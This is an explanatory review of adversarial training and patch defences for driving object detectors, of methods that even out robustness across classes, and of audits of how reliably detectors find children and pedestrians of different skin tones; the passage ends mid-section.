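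Zhang, Hou and Yuan tried to lower the price of adversarial training for LiDAR detectors. Their method, balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), trains on the clean and the attacked version of every scene and gives more weight to whichever the detector currently handles worse. It first turns the two losses into shares that add up to 1:

p_clean = e^(−L_clean) / (e^(−L_clean) + e^(−L_adv)), and p_adv = 1 − p_clean

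Each version then gets the weight

w = −(1 − p)² log p + 0.5

and BAFT scales the two weights so that they also add up to 1. If the loss is 1 on the clean scene and 2 on the attacked one, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and the final weights are 0.30 and 0.70. The constant 0.5 stops either version from dropping out of the training.

The table gives the mAP on KITTI for ordinary training, conventional adversarial training and BAFT, in that order. The training attack moved points by up to 5 cm in a single step, and the test attack moved them by up to 10 cm in 40 steps.

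| Detector | Clean scenes | Scenes with moved points |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.6 / 65.6 / 70.4 | 49.3 / 85.0 / 77.3 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 74.4 / 73.2 / 76.6 | 59.7 / 69.7 / 78.4 |
| PDV | 75.9 / 71.7 / 74.3 | 46.8 / 87.6 / 76.6 |
| Part-A² | 74.9 / 72.7 / 74.1 | 56.2 / 83.3 / 82.1 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.0 / 73.3 / 75.2 | 35.4 / 60.5 / 67.5 |
| PointPillars | 67.2 / 64.7 / 65.2 | 4.9 / 47.2 / 44.9 |
| 3DSSD | 71.5 / 69.9 / 71.3 | 13.6 / 34.7 / 31.8 |
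| PointRCNN | 72.6 / 70.9 / 72.3 | 10.5 / 38.4 / 35.2 |

On clean scenes, BAFT scored higher than conventional adversarial training for all eight detectors, and for most of them it came close to or surpassed ordinary training. In a separate test on PDV, it beat simply adding the two losses by 0.8 points on clean scenes and 4.1 points under attack.

But some of the scores under attack are implausibly high. After conventional adversarial training, SECOND scored 65.6 on clean scenes and 85.0 on attacked ones, and PDV and Part-A² also scored higher under attack. One likely reason is that the attack uses the true boxes to decide how to move each point, so the moves contain hints about where the objects are, and a detector can learn to use them. All the detectors that scored higher under attack use voxels, for which Zhang, Hou and Yuan had reversed the direction of the moves.

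The results for PointPillars, 3DSSD and PointRCNN are more believable. Both kinds of training greatly improved all three detectors' scores under attack, but none came near its score on clean scenes. For these detectors, BAFT scored 0.5 to 1.4 points higher than conventional adversarial training on clean scenes but 2 to 3 points lower under attack.

The gains were smaller against other attacks. When an attack removed 2% of the points, the average mAP of the eight detectors was 45 after ordinary training and 51 after either kind of adversarial training. This small gain matters because removing points is the more realistic attack. When the attack added points, adversarial training sometimes did harm. It lowered PointRCNN's mAP from 56.8 to 30.4 under that attack and from 72.6 to 36.9 on clean scenes. BAFT lowered these scores less, to 54.5 and 63.1.

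Training SECOND against removed lidar points with BAFT also helped when there was no attack, because snow and dirty sensors remove points too. SECOND's mAP rose by 3.1 points on scenes with missing laser beams, by 0.9 in simulated snow, and by 3.6 when Zhang, Hou and Yuan deleted half the lidar points on every object at random.

These scores are averages over cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and Zhang, Hou and Yuan don't report BAFT's effect on each class. BAFT balances clean scenes against attacked ones, but it doesn't balance the classes. PointPillars has an mAP of 44.9 under attack, so its three APs add up to about 135 and at least two classes must have a usable score. The remaining class could still be close to zero, and it could be any of the three.

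### Training on one class and attacking another

Training against attacks on one class may do little to protect another. In *AdROD*, researchers trained one YOLO detector on stop signs with adversarial patches and another on people with such patches. They then tested both detectors with patches on stop signs, people, traffic lights and cars. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the object, gave it the wrong class or placed the bounding box badly. The last column of the table gives results for their own defence, which changes the detector in every frame and uses no attacked images for training.

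| Attacked object | Type of patch | ASR, undefended | ASR, trained on stop signs | ASR, changing detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | RP2 | 70.1% | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| Stop sign | FTE | 85.1% | 18.7% | 21.8% |
| Stop sign | SysAdv | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Stop sign | SysAdv, smooth | 37.5% | 9.3% | 15.3% |
| Person | Rectangular | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Person | Square | 58.7% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
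| Traffic light | Same width as the light | 44.3% | 23.4% | 9.6% |
| Traffic light | Wider | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car | Fixed position | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |
| Car | Free position | 86.8% | 50.4% | 28.8% |

Adversarial training on stop signs cut the attack success rate for stop signs by roughly three quarters. It didn't reduce the rate for people, and when the attack on them used square patches, the trained detector did slightly worse than the undefended one. The results for cars and traffic lights fell between those for stop signs and people.

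The patches on people also had a different design from those on stop signs, so the class may not be the only reason. A further test, which separates the two better, used stop signs covered with faint, semi-transparent patterns that neither trained detector had seen. The detector trained on people did noticeably worse than the one trained on stop signs, and here they differed only in the class they had trained on. The result was similar outdoors, when the researchers drove towards a real stop sign with a printed patch stuck on it.

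The detector probably learns what a particular object looks like around a patch, such as the red rim of a stop sign, which helps little in detecting a person in a coat. If so, developers who train only on patched pedestrians can't assume that cyclists are safe too. Some protection might carry over because pedestrians and cyclists look alike, but the researchers tested neither cyclists nor motorcyclists. They also tested the person-trained detector only against attacks on stop signs, so its benefit for people is unclear.

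### A different detector for every frame

To make a patch, an attacker usually needs a detector to test it on. AdROD, the defence that gives the paper its name, makes this harder by generating ten new detectors for each camera frame. A small network takes random numbers and turns them into changes to the weights of an ordinary YOLO detector. If a layer of that detector has the weight matrix Θ, the new layer has

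Θ′ = Θ + BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices. A layer with 512 × 512 weights has 262,144 of them, but with matrices four numbers wide, B and A together have only 4,096 entries. This makes the defence affordable. A network that generated complete sets of weights would need 635 million parameters, and AdROD's needs about 10 million.

Varying the weights isn't enough to stop a strong patch, so AdROD also gives each generated detector its own scrambled version of the image. The same random numbers also determine how the pixels are shuffled within 4 × 4 blocks, and the detectors are trained on shuffled images so that they can still recognize objects in them. In a test with SysAdv patches on stop signs, the attack success rate was 61% with varied weights alone, 50% with shuffling alone and 20% with both.

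Ten detectors also produce more false boxes. If AdROD kept every box that any of them reported, its mAP on clean images would fall from 56.2 to 42.4. It therefore keeps confident boxes, but keeps doubtful ones only where the ten detectors differ most, because a patch tends to fool only some of them, while a false box in an ordinary scene usually gets a similar score from all ten. After AdROD merges the results with those of the original detector, its mAP is 54.1, about the same as the 53.9 of the two adversarially trained detectors.

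The ASR for people was 17.2% and 8.8%, far below that of the detector trained on stop signs. That comparison makes both defences look somewhat better than they are, because the attackers had made the patches for the undefended detector. In a further test, run only on stop signs, attackers who knew everything about AdROD except the random numbers raised the ASR from 19.5% to at most 25.7%.

AdROD's main drawback is that it is slow. On a computer designed for use in vehicles, it processed 5.4 frames per second, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.6 metres between frames at that rate. A second version runs only the original detector until an object it has been tracking suddenly disappears for three frames, and then starts the others. This version processed 68.7 frames per second in normal driving and 13.9 under attack.

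The faster version starts the defence only when a detected object disappears, so the defence stays off if the detector never finds the object. This is unlikely with a patch on a stop sign, because the car first sees the sign from far away, where the patch doesn't work yet. But a pedestrian in adversarial clothing who steps out from behind a van could be invisible to the detector from the first frame. The researchers suggest running the full defence at regular intervals as a fallback.

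### Patterns that cover more of the body

Most defences against patches assume a patch of modest size. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested larger patches against a defence called FNC, which limits how strong the features can be at any point in the image, because patches tend to produce unusually strong ones.

The standard patch had sides a fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's bounding box. In a box 60 pixels wide and 160 tall, it would cover about 12% of the area. At this size, Faster R-CNN with FNC kept an AP above 53 for people, compared with 37 for the undefended detector. The benefit disappeared when the patch's sides were one and a half times as long, a size that would cover 27% of the example box.

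However, FNC kept the AP above 60 against large patches made for the undefended detector. It failed only when the attacker had made the large patch with FNC in place. A larger area gives the attacker more room to find a pattern that gets around a particular defence, but only if the attacker knows that defence.

Nobody walks around behind a board that size, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues printed their patterns on shirts and trousers, which cover far more of the body and look less odd. They tested nine defences for Faster R-CNN:

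- Five look for suspicious regions in the image and mask or weaken them before detection. LGS weakens areas with abrupt changes in colour, IDBD and Jedi look for areas with unusually irregular pixels, and SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained to recognise patches.
- FNC and APE clip unusually strong features inside the detector. APE does so only where it suspects a patch.
- UDF adds a defensive frame, a pattern around the image that its developers optimised together with attacking patches so that it counteracts them.
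- The last is adversarial training, in this case on faint noise over the whole image (at most 4 of 255 levels) and not on patches or clothes.

The researchers made one set of clothes to fool the undefended detector, another to fool the adversarially trained one, and a third to fool both of these and the detector with FNC at once. They filmed people turning in a circle 4 metres from the camera and counted an attack as successful when the detector placed no accurate box with a confidence above 0.5 on the person. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

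| Defence | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for the adversarially trained detector | Clothes made for three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 68.0 | 96.1 |
| Adversarial training | 5.5 | 76.6 | 64.8 |
| IDBD | 25.0 | 50.8 | 69.5 |
| UDF | 72.7 | 71.1 | 81.3 |
| LGS | 28.1 | 78.9 | 82.8 |
| Jedi | 78.9 | 83.6 | 87.5 |
| APE | 92.2 | 65.6 | 94.5 |
| SAC | 96.1 | 68.0 | 96.1 |
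| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 68.0 | 96.1 |
| FNC | 95.3 | 46.9 | 98.4 |

The third set of clothes succeeded at least 64.8% of the time against each of the nine defences, although its makers had prepared it for only two of them. The results with SAC and NAPGuard were exactly the same as with no defence, so these two apparently never detected the clothes as an attack.

Adversarial training did best. After training only on faint noise over the whole image, the detector was rarely fooled by clothes made to hide people from the undefended version. They worked just 5.5% of the time, even though they were a new kind of attack and covered a large area. In *AdROD*, training on patched stop signs did not make the detection of people more robust. Protection may have carried over much better from whole-image noise because that noise affects every object in view, including people.

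When the attackers designed clothes specifically for the adversarially trained detector, the attack success rate rose to 76.6%. Winter and colleagues did not run this test, and the result suggests that their scores are a poor guide to how well a defended detector resists an attacker who has a copy of it.

Some defences also make detectors worse at finding people who aren't attacking them. In simulation, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.5 for people in clothes with a random pattern. With SAC, the AP was only 48.5, probably because SAC misclassified the harmless pattern as a patch and erased part of the person from the image.

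The figures are only a rough guide to risk on the road. They are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that the test used only 128 frames. As in the test of visible-thermal clothing, the high confidence threshold probably overstates the risk. Attacks with the third set of clothes succeeded more than 80% of the time from the front against every defence, but most defences did better from the side, which is how a driver sees someone crossing the road.

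Most defences worked better against the adversarial clothes when the wearer was further away, but adversarial training worked less well. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attributed this to the trained detector's difficulty with small objects. Zhang and Wang had found the same weakness in 2019.

A person can also look small to the camera because they are short. The clothes' makers randomly shifted the pattern during design to make it work on different bodies, but they filmed only two people, aged 22 to 28 and 178 to 188 cm tall. The test doesn't show how well any of the nine defences would protect a child.

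## Training methods that aim for even robustness across classes

Most tests of adversarial training for detectors report averages over classes, which can hide a class that gained little. In image classification, where a network gives one label to a whole picture, researchers began checking classes separately in 2020 and found that adversarial training protects some much better than others. They have since developed many methods to reduce this difference. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, tried to even out robustness across classes in a detector, but the gap between cars and other road users did not close.

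### Unequal protection from equal data

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes with the same number of photographs in each. The table gives the network's error rates, as percentages, on its two hardest and two easiest classes. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels.

| Class | Clean images, ordinary training | Clean images, adversarial training | Attacked images, adversarial training |
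|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |

After ordinary training, the attack caused an error on every image in all four classes, so adversarial training helped each of them. But the adversarially trained network recognised about 66 of 100 attacked cars and only 17 of 100 attacked cats. On clean images, the error rate roughly tripled for both classes, an increase of 23.5 percentage points for cats and 4.3 for cars.

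Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found similar gaps between classes on several datasets. On CIFAR-10, every architecture they tried had much the same strong and weak classes, which suggests the cause lies in the images rather than in the network.

Hu and colleagues showed that robust training can widen the gap between classes when one is rare. Xu and colleagues proved that this can also happen when both classes are equally common but one is more varied. For example, if a single feature averages +2 in the more varied class (standard deviation 2) and −2 in the less varied one (standard deviation 1), the best cut-off is −0.34, which misclassifies 12% of the more varied class and 5% of the less varied one. If an attacker can shift the feature by 1, the averages are effectively +1 and −1, and the best cut-off moves to +0.24. On clean data, this cut-off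 misclassifies 19% of the more varied class and only 1% of the less varied one.

Cats may be difficult because they resemble other classes, however, rather than because they are varied. *DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that how well a robust network recognises a CIFAR-10 class depends on how similar the class is to others, and found no correlation with how varied the class is. Cats had the lowest accuracy under attack of five classes when the network was trained on cats and four other kinds of animal, but the highest when the other four classes were not animals. Cyclists may be difficult for the same reason, since they resemble pedestrians and motorcyclists.

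### What the remedies change

After each pass through the training data, Benz and colleagues raised the weight of every class with below-average accuracy by 0.05 and lowered the weight of the others by the same amount. Robust accuracy (the share of attacked images that the network gets right) rose by about 7 points for the weakest class, but the average over all classes fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so the other nine classes must have lost an average of about 10 points.

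Xu and colleagues found that reweighting errors works poorly on its own, partly because reducing one kind of error can increase another. A network can fail on an attacked image because it already gets the clean image wrong, or because the clean image lies so close to another class that a small change is enough to cause an error. When they gave more weight to the second kind of error for deer, those errors became rarer, but the network made more errors on clean images of deer.

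Their method, fair robust learning (FRL), therefore also changes the perturbation budget. If a class's error exceeds the average by more than a set margin, such as 5 points, FRL gives that class more weight and trains on stronger attacks against it, with changes of up to 16 levels instead of 8. In their tests, this raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 17.3% to 30.5% and the average from 43.6% to 47.3%.

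Balance adversarial training (BAT) sets the strength of the attack for each image. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, argue that a fixed attack pushes images from easily attacked classes too far, which makes them hard to learn from. BAT stops the attack as soon as the network's prediction changes, and trains on the last version the network classified correctly and the first it misclassified. It also discourages attacked images from drifting towards the same few classes. Sun and colleagues report that the worst class's robust accuracy rose from 18.8% to 29.7%, and the average from 47.1% to 55.5%.

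Removing the four hardest classes from the dataset raised the worst class's robust accuracy to 50.7%. This suggests that much of the problem comes from a few classes that are hard to tell apart. Developers of driving software can't remove classes this way, because vehicles will still encounter cyclists even if the detector has no class for them.

DAFA (distance-aware fair adversarial training) uses the similarity between classes directly. It measures how much probability the network gives to each wrong class on average, then moves weight from easier classes to harder ones, mostly between classes that the network confuses. If class i is harder than class j, the amount it moves is

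λ · p_i(j) · p_j(j)

Here p_i(j) is the average probability of label j for images of class i, p_j(j) is the average probability of the correct label for class j, and λ sets the strength of the reweighting. Suppose a network gives cyclists an average probability of 0.5 for "cyclist", 0.45 for "pedestrian" and 0.05 for "car". It gives pedestrians 0.7 for the correct label and 0.05 for "car", and cars 0.9 for the correct label. With λ = 1 and a starting weight of 1 for each class, the new weights are 1.36 for cyclists, 0.73 for pedestrians and 0.91 for cars. DAFA multiplies both the loss on clean images and the perturbation budget by these weights.

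CODA (class optimal distribution adversarial training) prepares for the worst plausible mix of classes. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, allow the class weights to differ from equal weights by a limited amount η, and calculate which permitted weights give the highest loss. The network then trains to minimise

mean of the class losses + √(η × variance of the class losses)

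If three classes have losses of 1, 1 and 4 under attack, the mean and the variance are both 2. With η = 0.5, the mean plus η times the variance is 2 + 1 = 3, the same as weighting the three losses by 17%, 17% and 67%. As long as every class keeps a positive weight, as here, evening out the losses by doing worse on the easy classes does not lower the result.

### How the methods did in other teams' tests

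The papers that introduced these methods each report better results than earlier work, often using different attacks. Two of the teams also retested older methods under strong attacks. The table gives average and worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. TRADES is a common form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image. WAT focuses on the class that currently performs worst, and CFA adjusts the attack to each class.

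| Method | Tests by Zhi and colleagues: average / worst | Tests by Lee and colleagues: average / worst |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.0 / 18.8 | – |
| TRADES | 49.5 / 24.5 | 49.8 / 21.3 |
| FRL | 46.1 / 26.4 | 44.7 / 25.8 |
| BAT | 44.9 / 21.9 | 45.9 / 17.8 |
| WAT | 46.8 / 30.9 | 46.3 / 28.6 |
| CFA | – | 50.8 / 27.6 |
| DAFA | – | 49.1 / 30.5 |
| CODA | 46.6 / 32.3 | – |

BAT did much worse here than in its own paper. In both sets of tests, its worst class was less robust than with TRADES, which has no class balancing. One likely reason is that BAT trains on attacks that barely succeed, so it doesn't prepare the network for strong ones. Its clean accuracy was the highest in both comparisons, which fits this explanation. FRL raised the worst class's robustness but, unlike in its own paper, lowered the average.

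DAFA and CODA look best, although the table's results for both come only from their own developers. DAFA raised the worst class by 9.2 points over TRADES and lowered the average by less than one point. CODA raised the worst class by 13.5 points over plain adversarial training and lowered the average by less than half a point. Compared with TRADES, CODA raised the worst class by 7.8 points and lowered the average by about 3.

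It is also unclear whether weak classes need stronger or weaker attacks during training. FRL and DAFA give them a larger perturbation budget, while CFA gives them a smaller one. All three improved performance on the worst class in tests by Lee and colleagues.

None of these methods helped much on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In Zhi and colleagues' tests, CODA raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 1% to 2%, or one more image out of 100.

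*GF-Score* (2026) lists more than half a dozen other remedies. Making hard classes more robust does not always make easy ones less so. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports a method that made both the five easiest and the five hardest CIFAR-10 classes more robust.

### Rare classes

All of these CIFAR-10 tests used equal numbers of each class, whereas driving datasets contain far more cars than cyclists. Two methods from 2026 address this imbalance, though again only for image classification.

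In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduce RobustLT, which trains on stronger attacks against rare classes and weaker attacks against common ones, while keeping the average strength the same. If cars outnumber cyclists ten to one and the average strength is 8 levels, a mild setting uses 7.2 levels for cars and 16 for cyclists. Very unequal strengths made the network less robust in their tests.

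Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, also track which class each misclassified image is assigned to. Their method, CGRm, regularly attacks the network during training and records these errors. If attacked images of a rare class are mostly misclassified as one particular common class, for example, CGRm pushes those two classes apart and leaves unrelated pairs alone.

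They tested it on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 50 times as many training images as the rarest. The test set has the same number of images for each class. The first two results columns give the robust accuracies, in percent, that Zhao and colleagues report for all ten classes and for the eight rarest. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | All ten classes | Eight rarest | Two most common |
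|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 28.9 | 15.5 | 83 |
| With DAFA | 28.7 | 18.6 | 69 |
| With RobustLT | 30.0 | 17.8 | 79 |
| RoBal | 32.3 | 24.5 | 63 |
| With CGRm | 33.0 | 25.1 | 65 |

CGRm raised the average, which counts every class equally, but the two most common classes lost about 18 points. Because those classes are also more common on real roads, the share of all road users that the network recognises under attack would probably have fallen there.

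RoBal, a 2021 method that mainly corrects for how common each class is, came within a point of CGRm. Zhao and colleagues' tests also suggest that this correction is important. When they removed it from a version of CGRm based on TRADES, robust accuracy for the eight rarest classes fell from 27.1% to 20.5%, more than when they removed any other part. Pushing confused classes apart added 2.5 points for the rare classes but lowered the average by half a point.

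### Class weights inside a detector

A detector has an additional source of imbalance, because one image can contain several classes at once. Chen and colleagues worked with SSD, which starts from a dense set of predefined boxes. During training, a predefined box matches an object if their IoU exceeds 0.5. The usual loss is an average over all N matched boxes in the image:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (classification loss of box i + localisation loss of box i)

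Chen and colleagues instead take the average within each class first and then average over the C classes in the image. If n_c is the number of matched boxes in class c, the class-wise loss is

L_C = (1/C) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σⱼ (classification loss of box j + localisation loss of box j)

where j runs over the boxes of class c. Take an image with eight matched car boxes and two matched cyclist boxes. In the usual loss, every box has a weight of 1/10, so the cyclist boxes have 20% of the total. In the class-wise loss, each car box has a weight of 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16 and each cyclist box 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which gives cyclists 50%.

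This matters for adversarial training because the attack is designed to raise the total loss. With the usual loss, it can do so mostly by disrupting detection of the cars, and the detector then learns little about attacked cyclists. This can happen even when the image has no more cars than cyclists, because a large object can match more boxes than a small one. One nearby car and one distant cyclist could produce the same eight-to-two split.

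Chen and colleagues also cap the loss of each box, so that one object with an extreme loss can't dominate the attack. They trained one detector with only this cap, which they call object-wise training, and another with both the cap and the class weights, so comparing the two shows what the weights add. The table gives AP out of 100 on VOC2007 photographs under a ten-step attack that maximises the class-wise loss, with a budget of 8 levels.

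| Class | Ordinary training | Object-wise training | Class-wise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 9.2 | 42.5 | 43.5 |
| Bicycle | 0.1 | 35.7 | 33.8 |
| Person | 1.6 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| Motorbike | 0.2 | 27.7 | 26.5 |
| All 20 classes (mAP) | 0.6 | 20.3 | 19.9 |

Both kinds of adversarial training helped every class of road user a great deal. But with class weights, the gap between cars and bicycles grew from 6.8 to 9.7 points, between cars and people from 11.4 to 11.9, and between cars and motorbikes from 14.8 to 17.0. All three gaps were also wider with class weights under two other attacks that Chen and colleagues tested. The lowest AP of any class, for cows, fell from 5.8 to 3.3 under the class-wise attack.

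Differences of one or two points may be due to chance, so these results don't prove that class weights do harm, but they do contradict the paper's claim that the method improves robustness evenly. They also don't show how well the method protects cyclists, because VOC labels the rider as a person and the bicycle separately.

Chen and colleagues explain the weak results by the photographs. Most VOC images contain few objects and few classes, and with only one class in an image there is nothing to balance. On COCO, whose images contain more of both, class-wise training did better than object-wise training. Its mAP was 14.2 compared with 10.0 under an attack on the labels, 15.5 compared with 14.0 under an attack on the boxes, and 23.7 compared with 21.1 on clean images. (With ordinary training, clean mAP was 45.1, so robustness was still very expensive.)

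Busy street scenes are more like COCO images than VOC images, so class weights might work better there. But Chen and colleagues report only averages over COCO's 80 classes, which don't show whether results improved for people, bicycles or motorcycles.

The wide gaps may also come from the method's design, which balances classes only within an image. If nine images show only cars and a tenth shows a car and a cyclist, the cyclist gets half of the weight in that image but only 5% across all ten. Also, in the algorithm printed in Chen and colleagues' paper, only the attack uses the class-wise loss. The step that updates the detector uses the usual loss, written L, so common classes still dominate what the detector learns.

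The newer classification methods could address both problems, because they set weights for the whole dataset and apply them to the network's own training, but they would need some adaptation. A classifier must choose one of its classes, whereas a detector can also treat an object as background, which is what happens when it misses a cyclist. Methods such as DAFA and CGRm, which consider which wrong class an object is assigned to, would have to include background among those classes. Otherwise, they might stop the detector from labelling cyclists as pedestrians without reducing the number of cyclists it misses completely.

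None of these studies used driving data, so it is unknown whether class balancing would make a driving detector more robust for cyclists or motorcyclists.

### Whether a lower average is worth it

The main objection to evening out robustness across classes is that it usually lowers the average, so the network makes more errors in total. The drop was clearest in the results of Benz and colleagues, and nearly every balanced method in the retests also had lower average robustness than TRADES.

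The usual argument for accepting lower average robustness to strengthen the weakest class is that some errors are more serious than others. Benz and colleagues give the example of pedestrians, who may be more important to detect than other classes. The strength of this argument depends on how much the average falls for each point the weakest class gains. If the weakest of ten equally common classes gains g points while the average falls by a points, the other nine together lose 10a + g points. The trade is worthwhile if an error on the weakest class is more than 1 + 10a/g times as serious as an error on another class.

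That factor is about 13 for the simple weighting by Benz and colleagues, and at most 1.8 for DAFA compared with TRADES. For CODA, it is at most 1.3 compared with plain adversarial training, but could be as high as 4.8 compared with TRADES. The better methods are therefore justified if missing a vulnerable road user is modestly more harmful than other errors, which is plausible.

Because cars outnumber cyclists, a small loss of robustness on cars can outweigh a larger gain on cyclists. Suppose a method finds 10 more of every 100 attacked cyclists but misses one more of every 100 attacked cars. With 15 cars per cyclist, as in nuImages, it misses 15 more cars for every 10 more cyclists it finds. The method is then an improvement only if missing a cyclist is more than 1.5 times as harmful as missing a car.

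Simply giving one important class a very large weight is a poor solution. When Benz and colleagues multiplied the weight of the weakest class by 100, using ordinary training and clean images, its accuracy rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%. A detector with a similar bias towards pedestrians would probably report many who aren't there and cause needless braking.

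Another argument for balancing is that an attacker can target classes that are rare in the data, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their paper on RobustLT. Against such an attacker, the accuracy of the weakest class matters more than the average.

But balancing robustness across classes can lower accuracy on clean images. Compared with plain adversarial training, CODA lowered average clean accuracy from 83.8% to 80.6% and raised the worst class by only one point. DAFA did better, lowering the average by 0.4 points and raising the worst class by 2.2 points compared with TRADES.

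The reply also assumes that the robustness gained for people is taken from cars. This may not be true of DAFA, which takes weight mainly from classes similar to the one that gains it. In the invented example above, pedestrians lose three times as much weight to cyclists as cars do. That may be the most efficient way to tell pedestrians and cyclists apart, but the greater harm from errors on people doesn't justify it, since both classes are people.

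## Differences among pedestrians: age, skin tone, pose and visibility

Detectors find some pedestrians less reliably than others, a difference that balancing robustness across classes doesn't address. Several teams have audited how often detectors miss different groups of pedestrians in images without an attack. The audits consistently found that detectors miss children more often than adults, but their results on skin tone conflict. The most recent audit also found that a pedestrian's pose affects detection.

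### Children

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, tested 33 detectors on photographs of people in streets and other urban places. All of the 24 best detectors missed children more often than adults, by 7 percentage points on average. (The paper prints "0.07 percentage points", but it gives miss rates as fractions of 1.)

The agreement among 24 detectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because Brandão tested them all on the same few children. About 41 of the 589 people in the photographs (7%) were children, so a gap of 7 points is about three children. Brandão was also the only person to label ages, and lists only two of the 33 detectors as deep neural networks.

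*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight neural-network detectors on images of 19,524 adults and 591 children. (The 2025 journal version is titled *Bias Behind the Wheel*.) The images came from four street-scene datasets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K. Two people independently labelled age and gender, leaving out pedestrians who were less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden. A pedestrian counted as missed if no predicted box overlapped their labelled box with an IoU above 0.5.

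The table gives the miss rates in percent. The first four detectors also find cars and other objects, while the last four find only pedestrians.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6 | 42.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4 | 44.3 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 26.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1 | 26.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| ALFNet | 36.6 | 53.5 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
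| CSP | 37.7 | 50.4 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| MGAN | 33.6 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| PRNet | 44.7 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| Average | 23.8 | 43.9 | 30.2 | 29.7 |

The 20.14% difference between adults and children in the paper's summary is in percentage points. In relative terms, the detectors missed children 85% more often than adults.

The general detectors had a wider gap in miss rates between children and adults (21 to 30 points) than the pedestrian-only ones (13 to 17 points), but they missed far fewer people. Faster R-CNN missed children five times as often as adults, yet no other detector missed fewer children. Choosing the detector with the smallest gap would mean choosing CSP, which missed half of all children.

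Li and colleagues also repeated the comparison with random samples of the adults, some as small as a fifth of the total, and the gap stayed about the same. The large number of adults in the test therefore does not explain the gap. The researchers did not test whether more children in the training data would narrow it.

They attribute the gap mainly to size, because both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes. A 1.2-metre child at 20 metres appears as tall in the image as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres. If a detector needs a person to be a certain number of pixels tall, it will detect the child 10 metres later than the adult, or 0.7 seconds later at 50 km/h. Brandão suggests that detectors also miss children because they run, bend down and sit more often than adults and are rare in the training data.

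A simulation supports the explanation based on size. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, placed different pedestrian models in the driving simulator CARLA and ran the transformer detector DETR on the images. DETR detected small-bodied pedestrians less well overall, but its confidence was about the same for small and large bodies near the car. The confidence comparison includes only pedestrians DETR detected, so it could miss a difference in how many went undetected.

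### Darkness, rain and fog

In the tests by Li and colleagues, the average miss rate rose from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night for adults, and from 41.3% to 63.2% for children. The gap between them grew from 22.5 to 25.5 points, which they interpret as darkness increasing the bias against children. But the percentages imply that only 71 of the children appeared at night, so the three-point increase corresponds to about two children. The children's miss rate also fell relative to the adults', from 2.2 times as high by day to 1.7 times at night.

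The evidence for a sex difference at night is stronger, because the night images show well over a thousand people of each sex. The detectors missed male and female pedestrians equally often by day, but at night they missed 33.2% of males and 36.6% of females, and all eight detectors missed females more often. Darkness may not be the only cause, however, because most of the night images came from a different dataset than the day images.

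The average age gap was almost the same in rain (21.6 points) as in dry weather (21.3). In rain, the gap was no longer statistically significant for three of the four pedestrian-only detectors, and the journal version suggests that rain may reduce bias. But the rainy images seem to contain only 20 children, too few to establish any but the largest differences.

In CARLA, the largest difference in recall between pedestrians of different body sizes fell from 9.5 points in clear air to 5.0 in the thickest fog. The smaller gap doesn't mean that fog is safer for children, because recall fell for everyone, and there is little room for a difference between groups when a detector finds hardly any pedestrians.

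### The dispute over skin tone

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) sorted pedestrians in BDD100K into lighter (types 1 to 3) and darker (types 4 to 6) groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which rates how easily skin burns in the sun. The paper used only bounding boxes of at least 10,000 pixels, because labels for smaller ones were inconsistent. It then tested eight versions of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN trained on COCO.

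The gap between skin tones depended on how precisely a box had to fit. With a required IoU of 0.75, the average AP was 67.1 for people with lighter skin and 55.9 for people with darker skin. With the more usual 0.5, the averages were 92.0 and 91.4. So the detectors found both groups about equally well but placed their boxes less accurately around people with darker skin.

That 11-point difference may matter less for driving than it seems to. A box of the right size that sits 15% of its width too far to one side has an IoU of 0.74, so it fails the strict test. On a person half a metre wide, that error is about 8 centimetres.

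Wilson and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap:

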